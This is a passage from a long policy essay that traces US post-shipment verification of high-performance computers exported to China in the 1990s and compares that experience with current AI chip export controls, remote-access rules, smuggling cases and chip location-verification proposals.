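| Checked | 1 |

The first group was out of reach because China would not apply the arrangement to earlier shipments.

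The second group resulted from a mismatch between the two countries' rules. The arrangement covered a computer only if the Chinese government had issued an end-user certificate for it. All 82 computers had been shipped without a license, and American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain a certificate for such shipments.

Only four of the 86 computers that reached China under the arrangement, about 5 percent, qualified for a check. The licensing records point to a similar share. Between early 1998 and March 1999, Commerce approved 21 licenses for computers going to China, while the agencies cleared 442 notices for sales without a license. It was predictable from these records that the arrangement would miss nearly all the trade.

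China's refusal fully explains the first 105 missing checks but only partly explains the next 82. China set the certificate as a condition, but the United States could have required exporters to get one as soon as the arrangement took effect. Commerce could then at least have asked to see the machines in the second group.

Commerce told GAO that asking to visit either group would be "futile" and a poor use of its staff. GAO answered that the law still required the checks. Both were right, because Congress had ordered visits that required the Chinese government's consent.

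One of the earliest checks may have found a problem. Cupitt and Murayama reported that the two governments had carried out at least two checks, one of them involving a computer company. The company had allegedly given American authorities compliance letters that Chinese officials had never signed, and its representatives in China had reportedly sold machines without much concern for who would use them. Cupitt and Murayama wrote "allegedly" or "reportedly" when they had only one source.

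Commerce completed only one check in the first year and rated it favorable. The visit Cupitt and Murayama describe may have happened later, or Commerce may have decided that faulty letters did not affect its finding about the computer.

### The certificate rule of January 1999

On January 14, 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration published a rule to close the gap. It required exporters to obtain a Chinese end-user certificate for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to China, with or without a license, and report it to the bureau. The rule applied to computers shipped after February 11, more than seven months after the arrangement took effect.

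Exports continued in the meantime. Companies had shipped 86 computers to China in the 145 days before November 18, 1998, and another 86 days passed before the rule applied. At the same pace they would have shipped about 50 more, and the true number was probably higher because sales were rising quickly. Including the earlier 82, at least 130 computers probably went to China during the gap without the document needed for a check. Because of the six-month limit, a certificate issued late would soon have been useless for them too.

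Under the new rule, a Chinese buyer of an American computer had to get a certificate from its own government stating who would use the machine and for what. A bank that wanted a server therefore had a reason to press MOFTEC for the certificate. But the certificate only made the computer eligible for a visit, which MOFTEC could still refuse or postpone.

In the law's second year, checks in China rose to 46. If companies shipped that year's 473 computers at an even rate, about 360 left after the certificate rule took effect, and the checks covered about 13 percent of those.

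The missing certificates no longer explained most of the unvisited machines. Understaffing may have been one reason for the lack of visits. The Cox Report stated that the responsible Chinese office had five employees, who would have had to arrange about nine visits a week to cover 473 computers in a year. Issuing 473 more certificates would have been less of a burden, adding only about 6 percent to the 8,000 import statements the ministry already handled each year. But the Chinese government could have hired more staff if it had wanted more visits.

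According to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, as posted online in 2004, China did not issue certificates for companies that were not legal entities under Chinese law. Exporters to these companies submitted an American form instead. The guidance does not explain how this affected visits, but the companies would have lacked the certificate on which the 1998 arrangement depended.

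The same guidance described a stricter procedure for more sensitive licensed sales. When the buyer was a military organization or a university, or the computer was especially fast, the US government would most likely want the buyer's government to certify the security safeguard plan. The buyer signed the plan and took it to the government agency, which certified it and gave it to the American embassy. The exporter could explain the process to the agency but could not handle the signed plan, which made it harder for a seller or dealer to supply a forged approval.

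In the October 2000 release on the 100th check, Amanda DeBusk, who headed export enforcement, called the negotiations "an arduous process" that had taken more than 15 years and several administrations. She praised MOFTEC's cooperation but said the arrangement still needed improvement.

### The understanding of April 2004

DeBusk's successors had more trouble. According to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government report on a conference speech and a press briefing, the Chinese had frustrated American teams for years.

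In April 2004 the Commerce Department reached the End-Use Visit Understanding through an exchange of letters with China's Ministry of Commerce, which had taken over MOFTEC's work the year before. The Commerce Department's fact sheet *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) says the understanding set out procedures for visits and a way for the two sides to consult when a problem arose. It does not include the letters or explain whether the six-month limit still applied.

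The department openly tied the understanding to trade. In one place in the fact sheet, it said that settling the issue "will allow" more high-technology exports to China, with safeguards, but elsewhere it expressed only a "hope" that this would happen. At the same meeting, the two governments signed or exchanged several other documents, on subjects including shipping, food safety and trade shows. They also agreed to study China's status as a non-market economy, which affected American anti-dumping duties. China therefore had several reasons to want the meeting to succeed, but the fact sheet does not describe any of these as given in exchange for visits.

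That October, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said that American teams were visiting on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. His statement covered six months of an agreement that his bureau had helped secure. The limits GAO had found in such visits earlier that year also applied to his finding of no diversions.

Juster also said that his bureau could be more flexible about licenses when a country gave American officials the access they needed, but not when it refused or made access very difficult. This would affect companies through the licenses their suppliers received.

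Discussions continued after the understanding. In a joint statement in April 2006, BIS and the Chinese ministry praised "significant progress" but called full implementation essential to trade in civilian high technology (BIS 2006). The wording suggests that at least one side thought some of the 2004 commitments were still unfulfilled. The two ministries also agreed to set up a working group on high-technology and strategic trade.

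In June 2007, BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) changed the rules on Chinese end-user statements and created an authorization for "validated end-users." A Chinese site that passed an American review in advance could then receive specified goods without a license for each shipment.

Commerce considered on-site reviews critical to the program but started it without a separate agreement with China to allow them. As a stopgap, officials tried to use the 2004 understanding, which predated the program. They had made a similar mistake in 1998, when they negotiated visits for licensed computers even though most sales needed no license.

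### Penalties for companies whose government delays a check

Delays were a serious problem again by February 2022, when the bureau added 33 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List of companies it had been unable to check. Exporters could not use license exceptions to ship to a listed company and had to get a signed statement from it before sending goods that needed no license. Not every missed visit was a refusal, because the pandemic had also made travel in China difficult.

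On October 7, 2022, the day it announced broad new controls on AI chip exports to China, the bureau set a timetable for responding to blocked checks. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days after the bureau requested it, the bureau would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a completed check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. Exporting American goods to a company on that list requires a license, which is often refused.

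Duncan Hunter's 1999 bill would have stopped sales to every buyer in a country with overdue checks, whereas the 2022 policy singles out the company that the bureau has been unable to visit. A company that could lose its American suppliers then has a reason to press its own ministry to schedule the check. The policy can be unfair, since a company that welcomed inspectors may still be listed because of its government's decision.

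The bureau put 31 more Chinese organizations on the Unverified List on the day of the announcement. By mid-December the Chinese ministry had allowed a series of checks, and the bureau removed about 25 Chinese names from the list. It removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the Commerce Secretary visited China. Russia kept preventing checks despite the threat, and in December 2022 the bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

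The two governments do not appear to have published an agreement replacing the 2004 understanding. As far as public information shows, in October 2026 an American official still needs the Chinese ministry's cooperation to make a visit, and the main American response to a delay is to restrict the company.

### Whether incentives changed China's position

China's behavior changed several times, usually when refusing had become more harmful to its interests or cooperating more useful. For years Beijing allowed no post-shipment checks while it continued to receive American computers. It accepted visits after Congress had made them mandatory and while the American and Chinese presidents both wanted a successful summit. The number of visits grew after the United States made a Chinese certificate a condition of every sale. Visits became more regular in 2004, when Washington was offering more high-technology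 trade, and a group of overdue checks took place within weeks of the 2022 deadline.

Cupitt and Murayama found the same pattern elsewhere in Chinese export policy. Threats to trade privileges, a freeze on American export loans, and the prospect of nuclear technology had each brought concessions. China also stood to gain from easier licensing, since in the first half of 1998 the United States approved 386 of 510 applications to export dual-use goods there, a relatively low rate.

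The dates do not prove that incentives caused each change. Clinton certified China for nuclear cooperation in January 1998, so Beijing already had that benefit when it agreed to checks five months later. The checks in late 2022 coincided with the end of China's strict pandemic rules, which may have made visits easier to arrange. Beijing also had its own motive to cooperate, as Chinese officials told Cupitt and Murayama that their government wanted to be seen as a responsible power.

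The evidence suggests that China was willing to negotiate over admitting visitors but much less willing to give Americans a right of entry. It did not allow them to arrive without its consent in any of the published accounts, from 1998 to the present. A visit with consent could confirm where a computer was, but a ministry with something to hide could delay the visit until the evidence was gone.

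## How rising speed thresholds shrank the number of computers covered

China's conditions for visits affected fewer computers each year after 1999, because the United States kept raising the speed at which its rules applied. For Tier 3 countries, the speed above which an export needed a license rose from 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones in early 1998 to 190,000 for both by March 2002.

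| In effect from | License, civilian buyer | License, military buyer | Advance notice | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| August 14, 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
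| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| February 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| March 20, 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | None | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | None | 190,000 |
| 2006 | New measure replaces MTOPS | | | |

The last two visit levels are inferred from the link Congress made in October 1999 between visits and notices. They are consistent with guidance that BIS had online in 2004, in which it asked exporters to report licensed shipments to Tier 3 only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS.

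An exporter still needed a license at any speed if it knew the buyer would use the computer to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. But the separate, lower speed threshold for other military buyers ended in August 2000. By the end of February 2001, a company could sell an ordinary Chinese army unit a 25,000-MTOPS computer without a license or notice.

### How the visit level fell behind and caught up

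The Commerce Department set the license thresholds in its own regulations, so the administration could raise them quickly. The 1997 law set the thresholds for advance notice and post-shipment visits. The President could raise the notice threshold after a 180-day wait, but the law fixed the visit threshold at 2,000 MTOPS and gave him no way to change it.

When President Clinton announced the first increases in July 1999, the civilian license level rose at once, but the notice level could not rise until January 2000. The visit level would have stayed at 2,000 indefinitely, so Commerce would have had to visit computers that exporters could ship without advance notice.

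Congress fixed this in October 1999, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. From then on, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, any increase in the notice level also applied to visits. In the same act, Congress told the President to seek an "open and transparent" system of checks from China.

The BIS guidance gave no reason for ending the notices on March 20, but the notice level had probably caught up with the license level. A notice was useful only for a computer between the two levels, since anything faster needed a license. In January 2001 Clinton raised the license level to 85,000. The previous October, Congress had cut the waiting period for a change in the notice level to 60 days, and January 19, Clinton's last full day in office, was 60 days before March 20. If he reported to Congress that day that the notice level would also rise to 85,000, no computer was left between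 the two levels on March 20.

### How many computers dropped out

In November 1999 GAO reported that the government had approved 4,092 computers and upgrades for export to Tier 3 countries between November 18, 1997 and August 27, 1999. Their average rating was 3,568 MTOPS. Companies shipped far fewer than the government approved.

All 4,092 were above 2,000 MTOPS. If a share s of them were above 6,500, the average had to be at least 2,000 + 4,500 × s, so

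s ≤ (3,568 − 2,000) / 4,500 ≈ 0.35

At least 65 percent of the approved machines would have needed no notice or visit under the January 2000 level. Under the February 2001 level of 28,000, almost none would have needed either. The fastest computer approved for China was rated at 24,750, so none of China's 1,924 approvals would have required a visit. Only Saudi Arabia had approval for anything above 28,000.

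Buyers chose faster computers each year, so the actual number covered fell more slowly than this comparison suggests, but it still became very small. In 2001, Commerce received 16 license applications for computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China.

Coverage also shrank when countries left Tier 3, because the visit requirement no longer applied to them. Romania and Latvia moved to less restricted tiers. Even so, by December 2000 the number of countries in Tier 3 had grown from 50 to 52.

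### The case for higher levels

By October 1999 some single processors had passed the 2,000 MTOPS level. Advanced Micro Devices was selling one rated at 2,130 MTOPS, and Motorola one rated at 2,469. A machine with two of Intel's fastest Pentium III chips was rated at 3,177.

Visiting every such machine would have been impractical. A 1998 industry study forecast worldwide sales of about 550,000 four-processor servers in 2000. If one in a hundred had gone to Tier 3 countries, Commerce would have had about 5,500 more machines to visit, about 23 times the roughly 240 visits it made in the law's second year.

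Clusters were another reason to raise the levels. In December 2000 GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, above the license level of 28,000. India's Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research had a cluster. Another Indian facility, which was on Commerce's list of organizations that posed a risk of diversion to weapons programs, advertised its own design for linking workstations. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in February 2000 that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

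In his July 1999 report to Congress, the President conceded that the American military used computers of every speed and that no threshold was low enough to exclude significant military uses. He still wanted to raise the thresholds because he considered computers below the new levels too widely available to control. He also argued that the armed forces depended on a strong computer industry, as Reinsch had told the Senate the year before.

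### GAO's objections

GAO accepted that computers were getting faster, but it objected to how the administration chose the levels. Officials set them according to what manufacturers said they would sell. For example, they based the 12,300 MTOPS level on an eight-processor Intel server due in mid-2000. They also never defined "widely available". After GAO complained, Commerce defined "controllability" in February 2000 by the volume of sales, the type of processor, and how easily foreign users could assemble and maintain a machine. In May 2000 GAO told senators that the administration had relied on manufacturers' claims about their next processors instead of actual sales.

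The other objection was that nobody had assessed the risk, although the 1997 law required the President to do so. In August 2000 the President mentioned 22 military uses, but the 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials had used three of the study's ten categories because they lacked the staff to do their own review. The President did not explain what would happen if Russia or China had such a computer for any of the 22 uses.

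American engineers designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers rated between 4,000 and 6,000 MTOPS. Simulations of nuclear blasts ran on machines rated between about 10,500 and 21,100 MTOPS. From February 2000, a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could get nearly all of the machines in that range without a license.

Defense and Commerce replied that the President had met the requirement by identifying the health of the computer industry as the most serious security issue. GAO answered that the requirement concerned foreign military uses. It added that few of the exported computers went to Tier 3 countries, and that the President had given no evidence that licensing them would seriously harm the industry.

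### The levels and the machines on sale

Comparing each level with the computers available at the time shows how far ahead of the market it was.

| Announced | New level | Machine used to justify it | What was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 military | Intel server with four processors, 6,250 MTOPS, due July 2000 | In October 1999, a similar server rated 4,584 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian | Intel server with eight processors, 12,251 MTOPS, due July 2000 | In October 1999, a similar server rated 8,983 |
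| August 2000 | 28,000 for both | Server with eight processors, 26,000 MTOPS, due early 2001 | Single mass-market processors between 3,000 and 4,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for both | Server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, due early 2002 | By May 2002, only one of ten named makers was producing one |

The 1999 levels were about a year ahead of the market. This made sense for the military and notice levels, because a level that matched the market in July would have been out of date when the 180 days ended in January. The civilian level took effect immediately, so that reason did not apply to it. Servers with eight Intel processors had only reached the market that summer, and buyers who wanted to add a Pentium III processor had to have the maker modify it first. Forecast sales for 2000 were below 200,000, although the Defense Department said that servers with four and eight processors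 would be produced in the millions.

Manufacturers' forecasts could also be too optimistic. In October 1999 Motorola expected to have a processor rated at 4,630 MTOPS by July 2000, but the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was still below 4,000.

The forecast behind the 190,000 level was much less accurate. In December 2001 the administration named ten companies that it said would soon sell servers with 32 Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten for its August 2002 review and found that only Unisys was making one. The others planned theirs for 2003 or later or had no plans, partly because there was no software or market for them. A market research firm recorded no shipments of such servers in the first quarter of 2002. According to IT World Canada, Hewlett-Packard, the Itanium's biggest backer, had not yet released a server with more than 16 of the chips.

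Clusters make the 28,000 threshold easier to defend, since buyers could already build a system with a higher rating from uncontrolled parts. They are a weaker justification for the 190,000 threshold, which was well above the 70,000 known for clusters in 2000. Defense Department officials disagreed about whether other countries could build clusters that fast. Two of the department's offices thought they could, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought other countries still faced serious obstacles.

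GAO changed its position on clusters. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because a country could combine small computers into a cluster, and in 2002 Commerce quoted this to defend the new speed threshold. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run, and cited an October 2001 Defense Department study that found they did not match the overall performance of a single large machine. The State Department thought the difference mattered little for weapons design, because designers could usually wait for a slower computer to finish.

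The evidence therefore supports raising the level above 2,000, and probably to 28,000, but not to 190,000 when the administration did. GAO's objection about risk applies to every increase, because a computer whose export can't be controlled may still be dangerous, and a government needs to know how dangerous it is before it can plan a response.

### The replacement of MTOPS

Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all published reports that called for dropping MTOPS as the measure of computer performance. Government and industry specialists had found that a delivered system's performance could differ from its calculated rating by a factor of two.

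They did not agree on a replacement. A Commerce advisory committee looked at three:

- Counting processors would have avoided constant revisions as chips got faster, but experts could not agree on what counted as one processor.
- A ratio based on power use depended on the size of the computer's case, so two equally fast machines could get different results.
- A standard test program called Linpack measured real work, but the result changed with the operating system.

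Another proposal was to control only computers fast enough for the list of the world's 500 most powerful, so that the threshold would rise automatically with the market. Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, suggested basing the threshold on processors already in mass production. Sandia's proposal would have answered GAO's complaint about forecasts, but neither proposal addressed the military risk.

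The 1997 law made any change harder because it set its thresholds in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar members remove the measure from their list, but the United States refused, partly because its own law required the measure. The United States then raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone could make later agreements more difficult.

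In 2002 the State Department predicted that its partners would reject a similar measure based on billions of floating-point operations per second. But in December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second. Commerce adopted the measure in 2006. Leaving out whole-number arithmetic and shorter numbers brought it closer to what large scientific calculations need. Like MTOPS, it measured theoretical peak performance, and it did not solve the problem of clusters.

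### What remained of the 1997 law

In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls but had to keep them because of the 1997 law, and he recommended that the next administration seek its repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. In January 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson still described the law as in force.

The legal status of the visit requirement is less certain today. Even if Congress has left it in place, its speed levels use a unit that the regulations dropped in 2006, and it would cover only computers above whatever level now applies. In practice, Commerce no longer tries to visit every fast computer in Tier 3. Its 2022 policy on blocked checks applies to companies it has asked to visit.

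No known study has measured whether the controls slowed any country's weapons program. In the act for fiscal year 2000, Congress asked for related studies, including an annual assessment of how licensed exports of sensitive technology had affected American security and a review of computer exports to China, updated each year until 2004. GAO found in August 2002 that the Defense Department had not completed its part. GAO had recommended in 2000 that a panel of experts study ways to fix the controls, and it later listed that recommendation as implemented, so some review probably followed.

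In April 2001 the Energy Department finished its part of the China review, which covered nuclear weapons. It concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. By then an American company could sell China a computer rated at up to 85,000 MTOPS without a license, as long as it did not know the buyer worked on nuclear weapons.

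## How far the experience applies to tracking AI chips

AI chips are processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Two American companies, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), design most of the powerful ones subject to US export controls. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to export the fastest of these chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules, and after a sale it has the same problem its predecessor had with computers. This is the main argument for treating the computer checks as the closest precedent for tracking AI chips, though several writers on AI controls prefer other comparisons.

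### Rival precedents

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, cites computer controls, but those aimed at the Soviet Union in the 1970s. It discusses them alongside the encryption controls that the US government relaxed after a long debate in the 1990s. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) cites the satellite controls of 1998 as a warning that new chip rules could hurt American industry.

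The satellite case is about what controls cost exporters, and offers little help in finding a machine. Encryption is a poor match because, unlike a chip, it is software that anyone can copy. Uranium is a better match because inspectors can count it, and nuclear inspectors have long made random and short-notice visits, which American computer inspectors did not make in China. But nuclear inspectors work under treaties, while BIS agents in China still need the ministry's cooperation for every visit.

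The computer checks are therefore the closest precedent for an American inspector's legal position abroad and for what he can learn on site. They are a poorer guide to dealing with the number of machines, or with customers who use the hardware remotely.

### From MTOPS to total processing performance

The AI chip rules also start from a speed rating based on the manufacturer's figures. The rating is total processing performance (TPP):

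TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers, and if a chip can work with several sizes, the highest TPP is used. Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,840.

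According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the strictest category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a high performance density (TPP divided by chip area). Without the density test, a maker could replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones.

One H200 would rate about 370 million MTOPS, roughly 185,000 times the 2,000 MTOPS level at which Congress once required a visit. This estimate applies the MTOPS formula to the chip's 16-bit arithmetic and counts each computing unit after the first at 0.75.

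Sellers respond to both ratings by adjusting their products to stay under export limits. In 1999 some computer makers slowed their personal computers to stay under 2,000 MTOPS. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its controlled chips but had slower connections to other chips. When the rules changed, it offered the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below a limit of 2,400.

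Each rise in the MTOPS license level let more computers be exported without a license. In January 2026, by contrast, BIS relaxed its policy on chips with a TPP below 21,000 but kept the license requirement, so an exporter still has to name its customer to the government before shipping an H200 to China.

### More machines and fewer makers

American companies exported 390 high-performance computers to all of Tier 3 in the first year of the 1997 law. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 AI chips for China alone between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell.

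Data centers usually run these chips in servers that hold eight each, so the approved chips would fill about 110,000 servers, some 280 times the 390 computers. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

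The number of makers, by contrast, has fallen. At least half a dozen American companies sold the computers that caused trouble in the 1990s, while Nvidia and AMD account for nearly all the chips that matter here. In principle BIS could get most of the sales records from those two firms, but server makers build the chips into complete machines, and distributors resell many of those. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) claims that Nvidia itself proposed to sell through intermediaries that were "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The press release doesn't name the intermediaries, but it links to the license documents.

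The 1995 Stanford study listed large numbers and low prices among the things that make a computer hard to control. It put the thresholds for difficulty at several thousand machines at most and a price below about half a million dollars. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, citing Bloomberg, describes a smuggling deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia. That is roughly $37,500 a chip, or $300,000 for a server with eight. By both of the study's measures, AI servers would have been hard to control.

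But the study dealt with customers who each bought one or two machines. A company that trains large AI models buys thousands of servers and puts them in a few buildings, so there may be far fewer owners than the number of servers suggests.

### What a license for China requires

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets a list of conditions:

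- The total performance it sells to China and Macau can be no more than half of what it has sold in the United States for the same product. A company that had sold a million H200s to American customers could send China at most 500,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared.
- The exporter must confirm that no military or weapons user will own the chips or have remote access to them.
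- It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers.
- It must list the intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on the trained models to undisclosed users without permission.

The laboratory test is better than anything the government had in the 1990s, when nobody ran a computer to rate its performance. But the test, like nearly everything else on the list, takes place before the chips leave. The conditions do not include a site visit, access logs or a report of the chips' location, whereas the old security safeguard plans provided for visits and logs.

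Two things could narrow that gap. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the exporter's statements by any method it thought appropriate, which could include a visit if Beijing allowed one. Officials can also add terms to an individual license, and Nvidia has said its approvals are subject to strict conditions.

The old argument about civilian and military customers has also come back. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies, which together account for about 31 percent of the approved chips, as linked to the Chinese military. Its list is separate from Commerce's definition of a military end user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. In 1998 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Commerce disagreed in much the same way over Chinese telephone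 companies.

The government also has a financial interest that it did not have in the 1990s. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that the United States would receive 25 percent on the H200 sales.

### Linked chips

The clusters of the 1990s were slow at problems whose parts had to keep exchanging results. Training a large AI model is such a problem, and the industry has spent heavily on connections fast enough for thousands of chips to work on it together. AI chips are now normally used in clusters.

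A limit on each chip therefore does little to restrict what a buyer can build. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, warned about more than 1.3 million H20s that Nvidia was due to send to Chinese companies. Their combined TPP would be about 3.1 billion, equal to that of some 195,000 H200s. In practice they would match fewer H200s, because a system with more chips spends more time passing data between them. IFP also reported that Tencent had installed H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and judged this "very likely" a breach of the separate American rule on supercomputers. A buyer could break the rules by connecting chips that were sold legally, as the owner of a legal ten-processor Sun server could by adding a board.

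*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that tightening hardware controls will do little because Chinese companies will keep getting around the threshold with chips that fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that export controls cannot detect the pooling of weaker chips or verify how chips are used, and concludes that the chips themselves need mechanisms for doing both. The evidence on the H20 supports the papers' shared view that companies can get around export controls with weaker chips. It doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because nobody has yet tried on-chip mechanisms on a large scale.

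### Rented chips

Remote use was a minor concern in the 1990s, when most buyers wanted their own machine. Companies now routinely rent time on chips in another company's data center. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, after Chinese companies lost the right to buy the best chips, data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips and rented out the capacity.

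An inspector in Malaysia could match every serial number to the export record and find nothing wrong, even if all the programs on the machines came from China.

For years BIS did not clearly forbid this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply controlled chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s.

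Two features of the rule address problems that the 1990s controls left open. First, it adds up all the chips in "linked data centers" that share their work, even at different sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The MTOPS rules ignored ordinary network links. Second, it applies when the use changes later, so a data center operator that starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission at that point. The 1997 law did not cover a civilian owner who found a military customer a year after the export.

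In another respect the rule returns to the approach of 1996, since the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to record how each data center screens its customers and who owns them, and treats a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. So a company that wants to make a sale must again judge the buyer, and now the buyer's customers too. A Chinese renter could hide behind a firm with an unfamiliar name, as the Russian weapons laboratory did behind Pangea.

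The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS claims that some of the earlier renting was already illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable. BIS had also previously backed a bill to give it power over remote access. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

### Smuggling cases and the staff to find them

The Sun server passed through Hong Kong on its way to Changsha, and AI chips take similar routes. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over chips that allegedly went to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Apparently referring to the same case, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에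 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that month that a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro was under indictment.

These are allegations, but the sums are far larger than any in the 1990s, when IBM's subsidiary earned $2.1 million from the laboratory at Arzamas-16. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the smuggling was predictable because China had long obtained American technology this way and penalties had been rare.

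BIS cited the risk of diversion when its November rule extended license requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the 1990s, by contrast, American officials knew little about how often computers exported without a license to Germany or Canada were then sent to other countries.

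There are more inspectors than in the 1990s, but still few for the number of chips. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In fiscal year 2000 it made 684 post-shipment checks. Both totals cover goods of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

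Officers living abroad did about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS had 25 such officers when it asked Congress for money to employ more than 65. If 25 is also about right for 2025, each officer made about 65 checks that year, and 65 officers working at that pace would make about 4,200 a year. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

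Investigators also have tools that don't require a visit. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments under investigation, according to Reuters reporting summarized by Reason (2025), a small-scale version of the tags RAND proposed in 1996. Informants, such as employees who relabel shipments, can know things that a visit to the declared address would not reveal. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants between 10 and 30 percent of the fines their information brings in.

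### How a chip could report its location

A tracker in a crate stops being useful once someone finds it. Several proposals would instead have the chip itself answer a message from a known computer, and use the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that computer.

Suppose that a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server measures the time between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so

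maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. An answer from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

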